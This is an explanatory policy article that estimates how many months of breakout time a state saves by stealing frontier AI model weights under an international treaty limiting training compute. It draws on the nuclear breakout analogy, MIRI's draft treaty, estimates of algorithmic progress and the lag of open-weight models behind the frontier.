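# Stolen AI model weights as a head start in effective compute

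## Model weights, training compute and agreements that limit AI training

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run and modify the model without repeating its training, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips months. A state that steals the weights skips that work. This matters most where governments have agreed to stop large training runs, because each party wants to know how long a cheat would need to build a dangerous model, and stolen weights shorten that time.

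### How chips, time and data become weights

A language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words, turned into numbers), combines those numbers with its weights, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first. They improve during pretraining, which is usually the largest stage of the work. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming.

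Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that training sets a model's hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that people mostly cannot tell what those weights do by inspecting them. So a rival that knows exactly what a good model can do still cannot write down the weights that would produce it. It has to train its own model or copy someone else's.

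Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, with two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the correction. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using every weight on every token, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

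How long that takes depends on the chips. Analysts usually measure hardware against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. They convert mixed collections of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Nvidia's older A100 runs at a little under a third of the H100's speed, so 1,000 A100s count as about 315 H100e. MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

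Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation when they estimate training costs, and at that rate 10,000 H100e would take about 83 days to train the 400-billion-weight model. They give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so ten thousand would cost over $300 million, excluding buildings, electricity and staff.

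Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive, so a second copy costs about as much as the drive. Anyone who holds a copy still needs chips to run the model, and the file does not contain the methods and know-how used to make it, but the holder does not have to repeat the 83 days of training on 10,000 chips.

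### Breakout time, from uranium to chips

The idea of measuring a cheat's progress in months comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to break its commitments. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The governments that negotiated the deal aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade, so that inspectors would have time to notice a violation and other governments would have time to respond.

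The negotiators lengthened Iran's breakout time in two ways. They cut the number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, which reduced how fast Iran could enrich. They also capped its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, which increased the enrichment work left to do. Breakout time is roughly the remaining work divided by the enrichment speed.

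The cap on the uranium stockpile mattered more than it may seem. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to around 90 percent. Enriching from 0.7 to 4 percent, roughly the grade that power reactors use, takes about two thirds of the total separation work. A state that acquired enough reactor-grade uranium would therefore have most of the work done before it switched on a centrifuge. Similarly, a state that stole model weights would start with much of the training computation already done.

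The AI version replaces centrifuges with chips, separation work with training compute, and the bomb's worth of uranium with a danger threshold, the level of AI capability that an agreement is meant to prevent. The division stays the same, and it is workable because, as in the nuclear case, the bottleneck is physical and inspectors can count it. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

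The analogy fails in several ways, one of which is that enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges turn faster, whereas a capable AI model may speed up the building of its successor by writing software and helping with experiments. Scher and colleagues worry that AI that automates much of AI research could find more efficient training methods and so offset limits on hardware. If a stolen model helps the thief in this way, dividing a fixed amount of work by a fixed rate overestimates how long the work will take.

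Weights also differ from uranium in that they can be copied. Nuclear inspectors catch diversion largely by weighing and counting, which works because diverted uranium is missing from the store. A thief who copies weights leaves the owner's file in place. The owner loses only its exclusive hold on the model and may not find out, in which case some of the breakout time will have passed before anyone else knows about the theft. The thief can also run as many copies of the model as its chips allow.

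The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb. AI has no comparable threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set their limits low.

### A draft agreement with numbers in it

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty specific enough to use in calculations. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in human extinction. The treaty has fifteen articles, with the United States and China as the first members of an executive council and other states joining later. It is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using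 existing AI systems.

The draft sets three limits on training, each in total FLOP. The right-hand column below shows how long sixteen H100s would take to reach each limit at half their peak speed.

| Limit | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | about 2 weeks |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training above this | about 5 months |
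| 10^24 FLOP | No training of any kind above this | about 4 years |

Post-training is the further training, after pretraining, that makes a model useful for tasks. The table uses 16 chips because the draft agreement would require any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) to be in a monitored facility, and registration alone would not be enough. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The drafters call their numbers best guesses that need further study, but the numbers are consistent with each other, since a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need about four years to reach the amount of training compute at which the ban begins.

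Large facilities have no such margin. A facility with 100,000 H100e, again running at half speed, performs 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. At that size, the ban therefore depends on inspectors knowing what the chips are doing, and on what other states do if a government expels the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues take up this objection themselves. A critic could say that an agreement which leaves the chips in existence makes breakout time too short, whereas a country that had to rebuild its AI infrastructure from nothing might need a decade or more. They accept the shorter time as the cost of keeping today's AI in use, and rely on verification and enforcement to make up for it. Under the draft, a party has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. Sanctions can follow, and in the last resort targeted cyber or military action. A party that wants to leave must give twelve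 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A government that means to cheat will presumably not give notice, and then the only time the others have is the breakout time itself. (Other analysts have proposed explicit targets for how long it should be.)

A fixed FLOP limit also becomes less restrictive over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, which is why the draft restricts research into training methods as well as training. Analysts account for these improvements by measuring effective compute, which weights each operation by the efficiency of the method that uses it.

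### Why a cap on training leaves existing weights alone

A limit on training applies only to future training, so weights made before it took effect remain usable. MIRI quotes an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each of these models used at least ten times the compute at which the proposed ban begins. A state that copied one would not cross any of the three training limits, because it would not have trained anything, yet it would hold the product of a training run that it could not lawfully carry out.

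The 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training partly addresses this by limiting how much further anyone may train a finished model, but it counts only the new operations. A party that used 9 × 10^22 FLOP to post-train a model originally trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would need approval for the run but would stay under the cap, even though the original training used four hundred times as much compute.

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference (running the model) as well as training, and they expect those controls to be more invasive. Their draft agreement concentrates on training, so it makes most sense if the most capable existing weights are still tolerable in anyone's hands. That becomes harder to assume the later an agreement comes.

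The weights of some models trained above the ban's compute limit are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their developers released both as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A thief therefore gains only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best one it already had or could have downloaded for free.

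### What thieves are known to have taken

Few cases of stolen model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers letters that Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. In April, Senator Jim Banks had asked nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). That legislators have to ask suggests that people outside the companies can see little of this. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so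 a short list of known thefts is weaker evidence that few have occurred than a short list of missing uranium would be.

American companies have reported extensive distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of putting 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). By September three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) were accusing six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation can save a follower a lot of effort, but the follower doesn't get the original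 weights and still has to train a model on its own chips. Figures for distillation are therefore weak evidence of how often anyone steals weights.

Less valuable model weights do get stolen, however. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. In the first, the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). For the second, the business magazine Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data. None of these accounts mentions the weights of a frontier laboratory. Fireworks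 mostly runs open models, so the stolen weights were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. A state would gain almost no training compute from them.

The case for worrying about frontier weights is mainly that rivals have a motive to steal them. In July 2026 Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Defense One's report on the hearing, explains that stolen AI research lets a rival close a gap without spending the time and money on development. Khanna wrote in his letters that the theft of one advanced model could instantly wipe out the American lead.

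In 2025, Scher and colleagues gave a rough estimate of that lead. If the United States paused alone, they estimated, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But the parties to an agreement need to know how far a violator is from the danger threshold, not just how far one developer is behind another, and that depends on the violator's chips as well as the weights it starts from. If a government with a known number of chips copies the best model in the world and then breaks the agreement, how many months does the theft take off its breakout time?

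## Effective compute and how it is measured

To say how many months a theft takes off a state's breakout time, analysts first have to express the stolen model as an amount of work. A bare count of FLOP is misleading, because a FLOP buys more than it used to. A developer who spent 10^24 FLOP today would get a much better model than one who had spent the same amount in 2020, thanks to better designs and better data. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the physical operations by the efficiency of the method that performs them:

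E = A × C

C is the physical training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, relative to a reference method for which A = 1. E is effective compute, the number of FLOP the reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new method is three times as efficient as the reference, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the reference method performs twice as many operations but gets a weaker model.

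To analyze a theft, it is useful to write the equation as C = E / A, where C is the physical compute that a given method needs to reach a given level. To match a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, a state using the reference method would have to perform 3 × 10^25 operations, while a state using the better method would need a third as many. The choice of reference method is arbitrary. Changing it rescales every value of E, including the danger threshold, by the same factor, so comparisons stay the same as long as everyone uses the same reference.

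All this rests on the observation that, with a given method, capability rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, pictures this as a sloping line, with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. A better method shifts the line to the left, so that every capability level takes less compute, and A is the size of the shift. A single number is enough only if the line keeps its slope, and it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 in very small training runs, compared with an extrapolated factor of 22,000 in large ones.

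### From two training runs to a ratio

Researchers estimate A by comparing training methods, because it can't be measured directly from a finished model. They fix a level of performance, find how much training compute an older and a newer method each need to reach it, and divide the older method's compute by the newer method's. If a 2022 method needed 6 × 10^23 FLOP and a 2024 method needs 10^23, the newer method is six times as efficient. Over two years, that is a factor of about 2.4 a year, since 2.4 × 2.4 is roughly 6.

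Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement from 2020, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, so better methods alone had doubled effective compute about every 16 months.

The same Epoch AI piece objects that the answer depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, and the newer method looks only a little better. If the target is hard, early methods might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, and almost all of the improvement seems to come from the algorithms. An estimate of A is therefore specific to a task and level of performance, even when analysts quote it without stating either.

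Researchers report algorithmic progress either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so eight months gives about 2.8 and two months gives 64.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

For language models, the standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using the error (or loss) that each made when predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Few of these models reached exactly the same loss, so the researchers could not simply divide one compute figure by another. They fitted a formula to all the models at once:

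loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The original law also has a term for the part of any text that no model could predict, but most of their fits omit it. They treated better methods as if they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model's effective compute is six times its effective N times its effective D, by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If effective N doubled every 24 months and effective D every 12, effective compute would double every eight months.

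Their preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The result also depends on the form of the equation. The researchers tried around 90 variants and ranked them by how well each predicted models held out of the fit. The ten best variants together gave nearly the same median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to more than 200 a year.

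Ho and colleagues also calculate that, at their estimated rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 would have improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so multiplying A by C gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. They warn that the 22,000 is an extrapolation and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of that size. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training data, so their A includes both.

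The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it measures how well models predict text rather than the capabilities governments worry about. It also leaves out post-training, which has since become a much larger part of how developers improve their models.

### Progress at the frontier

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), an Epoch AI project with Google DeepMind, uses benchmarks instead of text prediction. Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compare models. Most are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks, so no single test covers a long period. The paper uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should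 score about 50 percent. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the scale can rank two models that never took the same test.

To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed a straight-line relationship:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from families of models, each trained by one developer at several sizes with the same algorithms and data, because only compute varies within such a family. Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

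The weakest part of the estimate is k, because only three model families had enough data to measure it, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models in each. Using Llama 2 gives about fourfold progress a year and using Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, with a full range of 1 to 50. The Llama 3.1 models seem to have gained relatively little from extra compute, which increases the share of the field's improvement attributed to better methods. The researchers distrust that result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

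### The falling cost of an old level

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the team that drafted the treaty, appeared in the same month and gives much higher numbers. The post estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once someone has reached it.

The MIRI post's method uses less statistics than the other two. It takes compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score thresholds, it selects the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. It then draws a line through those models' training compute over time. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the threshold.

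For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median slope is 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average that gives more weight to thresholds with better data is 57-fold a year, which the post rounds to 60. The individual slopes range from about 2 to 30,000, and the highest shows how a few models can distort the results. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same score with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The slope is so steep because Grok 3 used much more compute than the score required, not because training became that much more efficient in a week.

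One reader objected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the numbers without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models can look better than they are. Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

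Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with around a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly fortyfold in a year. But the newer model also reasons at length, and it cost more to run.

The post's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given score falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the post's author forecast that someone should be able to match its score a year later with 1.9 × 10^23. The reader who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. The two disagreed much less about the speed of catch-up than about whether the lines on the graph could prove it.

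### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

If A were one number that multiplied every FLOP, frontier progress and catch-up progress would happen at the same rate. A method that gets three times as much from each operation would cut the compute needed to reach any earlier capability level to a third, and would also take a leader as far as three times the compute used to. The two rates differ because followers have help that the leader did not have.

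Much of that help comes from the leader's model. A follower can train on its outputs (distillation) or use it to write training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, but it does not let a developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP reach a higher level with another 10^25. *Rosetta Stone* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate for this reason, while MIRI includes them because followers will normally use whatever models exist. Followers also know that the leader's level of capability can be reached, and sometimes know roughly how the leader reached it.

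Frontier progress is harder to observe, because it involves a training run that never happened. To know how much a new method is worth at the frontier, one would have to train a model with the old method at today's scale, and nobody spends hundreds of millions of dollars on an outdated recipe. Researchers extrapolate from smaller models, which is why so much depends on k. Catch-up leaves a record of real models with release dates and estimated compute. (The *Rosetta Stone* researchers tried a similar direct calculation in an appendix. It gave a median of about 10 a year and a range from 2 to 400, and they considered it less reliable than their main method.)

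*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. In its model, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h(i) is the amount of compute that an investment of i dollars buys at current chip prices, and the training method f_a turns that compute into performance. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment reaches a higher level, for the leaders as well as everyone else. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, but by then the leaders were training much more capable systems.

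A capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead, especially if they also spend more. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, a leader that keeps up this growth increases its effective compute 15-fold a year, while a follower with a fixed stock of chips increases its own threefold. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and that others will follow as costs fall.

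For an agreement with a danger threshold, the access effect matters more. The threshold is fixed, so a state that crosses it is no less dangerous when another state is further ahead. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that actors have only the models they train themselves, but they mention theft of parameters (weights) as one way an actor could get a model without training it. Theft gives the thief immediately what the access effect would have given it later. If the compute needed to train a model of given capability falls threefold a year, a state that can afford a tenth of the compute behind a new frontier model has to wait about 25 months before it can train an equal one. The wait is about 15 months if the requirement falls sixfold a year, and about 7 months if it falls sixtyfold.

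### Estimates since December 2025

Later work has not settled on a rate. Epoch AI's essay, whose author contributed to several of the studies it reviews, estimates progress at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. The author admits that the guess might be different on another day. As one check, the essay compares GPT-3 from 2020 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and the gap corresponds to a two- to fivefold gain per year.

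The essay also gives reasons to doubt the high estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's method should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. That is hard to believe, because their designs don't differ enough. The author suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and part of the rest from gains that appear only in large training runs. Statistical estimates also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the results a great deal in either direction.

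Some other recent figures are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.92 on a logarithmic scale), with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That paper is mainly about how much work a running model gets from each FLOP, and its main input is the falling price of inference, which alone would give a factor of about 3.2 a year (1.17 on the same scale). The other three inputs, which lower the pooled rate, are existing training estimates, including the 2024 one by Ho and colleagues, so the paper adds no new measurement of training.

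*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models still described the scores attainable by later ones, with an error below 2 percent. The attainable score kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. On most of these tests, then, the same compute yielded about the same score at the end of the period as it had before, which would make A close to constant. That is hard to reconcile with tenfold yearly progress, unless the gain is concentrated in subjects such as mathematics, where developers have put in the most effort.

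The table puts the yearly estimates side by side.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 (best guess 20) | 2 to 200 |
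| Epoch AI | Informed guess, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are 95 percent intervals, some are 80 percent intervals, and others span the results of different methods.

### The rate that a theft calls for

Stealing a model saves the thief the compute it would otherwise have needed to match that model using the methods available at the time of the theft. The relevant rate is catch-up progress, because the thief would be using current methods to reach a level that someone else had already reached. Frontier progress becomes relevant later if the danger threshold lies above the level of any model trained so far, because there is then no leader's model to learn from on the last part of the way.

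The choice of rate makes a large difference. The model with 400 billion weights, for example, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The table shows how much physical compute a state would need to rebuild it one and two years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
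| 16-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^22 FLOP |

If the compute needed to rebuild the model falls threefold a year, a state that steals the model when it is a year old saves 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, the state saves a twentieth of that. Faster progress makes old weights less worth stealing, because the thief could have rebuilt the model with less compute. The rate makes no difference for a model stolen on the day its training ends, because the thief saves the compute its own methods would have needed that day.

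Faster catch-up is still bad for an agreement. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI's drafters cited, rebuilding the one-year-old model takes twelve times the 10^24 FLOP at which their ban begins. At a sixtyfold rate, rebuilding it takes less than the ban threshold, and after two years it takes only 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft begins to require approval. A state would then have little need to steal the weights. However, nobody has shown that a sixtyfold rate holds for two years in a row, so the figure in the table's bottom right-hand corner is the least reliable.

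For a follower that can read the field's papers and use its models, a factor of 10 to 20 a year seems the most defensible assumption. The MIRI author, the critic and the direct calculation in the *Rosetta Stone* appendix all arrived in or near that range. A state under an agreement may progress more slowly, because if it cannot query the leading models, it loses some of the help that makes catch-up fast, although it can still learn from open-weight models. Its rate would then be closer to the frontier estimates, and a theft would save it more.

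These rates all describe the field's most efficient developers, and the thief may not be one of them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of models that do not reason at length, found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied. So A depends at least as much on who trains the model as on the year. A state whose methods required ten times as much compute as the best would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP to rebuild the one-year-old model, even at the sixtyfold rate. The stolen weights would therefore save it ten times as much compute as they would save a top developer.

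## What exactly the thief no longer has to pay for

Analysts can state the gain from a theft in three ways, which often give different answers:

- Replacement cost is the physical compute, in FLOP, that the thief would need to train an equally good model with its own methods.
- Distance covered is the stolen model's share of the effective compute needed for the danger threshold.
- Calendar lag is how many months behind the leading developers the thief was before the theft.

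Suppose a leading developer has a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to the developer's own methods. A rival state's best model has 10^26. The state's methods get half as much out of each operation, so its A is 0.5. The parties to an agreement have set the danger threshold at 6 × 10^27, and effective compute at the frontier has been growing 20-fold a year.

To build an equal model, the state would need 6 × 10^26 / 0.5 = 1.2 × 10^27 operations, which is the replacement cost. The model has a tenth of the effective compute at the threshold, so the distance covered is 10 percent. The leader's model is six times ahead of the state's, and the calendar lag is the time in which the frontier grew by that factor:

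lag in months = 12 × ln(6) / ln(20) ≈ 7

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Replacement cost | Distance covered | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 10% | 7 months |
| State's methods are twice as efficient | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 10% | 7 months |
| Threshold is ten times higher | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1% | 7 months |
| Frontier grew 5-fold a year | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 10% | 13 months |

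Khanna's warning that one theft could wipe out the American lead is about calendar lag. He could be right even if the thief still had to do 99 percent of the computation. Breakout time depends on the threshold and on the thief's own methods, neither of which affects the lag.

Test results can make the remaining training work look misleadingly small. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a model with a tenth of the threshold's effective compute is only one tenfold step below it. That model might perform fairly close to one at the threshold, even though nine tenths of the training work remains.

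### What the thief already had

The figures in the table are gross, meaning they don't subtract what the state already had. The head start is the stolen model's effective compute minus that of the best model the state already had or could download. In the example, that is 6 × 10^26 − 10^26 = 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. The net compute needed to replace the stolen model falls to 10^27 FLOP, and the net distance covered falls to a little over 8 percent.

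The baseline takes off less than one might expect. The state was only seven months behind, yet the theft still saves it five sixths of the compute in the leader's model. This is because effective compute grows exponentially, so the last few months of progress account for most of the total. If someone released an open-weight model with 3 × 10^26, the lag would shrink to under three months, and the theft would still save half the compute. (The subtraction assumes that the state could have continued training its old model. If it had to start again from nothing, the old model would save it no compute on the way to the threshold, but the stolen one might not either.)

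Open-weight releases can also wipe out the gain. Epoch AI rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Both Kimi models are free to download. A state that stole GPT-5 on its release date would have had a better model than the free ones for about eight months, but one that stole it in May 2026 would have gained nothing measurable on this index. The scores have wide error margins, so the date when the free models caught up is approximate.

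In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee makes the same point about price. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights have little marginal value. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

### How large the gap is now

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in just 5 percent of the statistical resamples. If the open model must score higher outright, the estimated lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5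 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Every model at the frontier of the same index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months, in a comparison that runs through December 2025. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes the same seven-month lead when he works out what the parties would want from an agreement.

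Government testers have found similar gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tested only cyber capabilities. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

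The gap seemed to be closing in July, when Moonshot's new Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and Moonshot planned to release the weights, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June, and later tests have again found gaps of about half a year. The studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in October. Both tests are narrow, so they don't rule out a smaller gap elsewhere.

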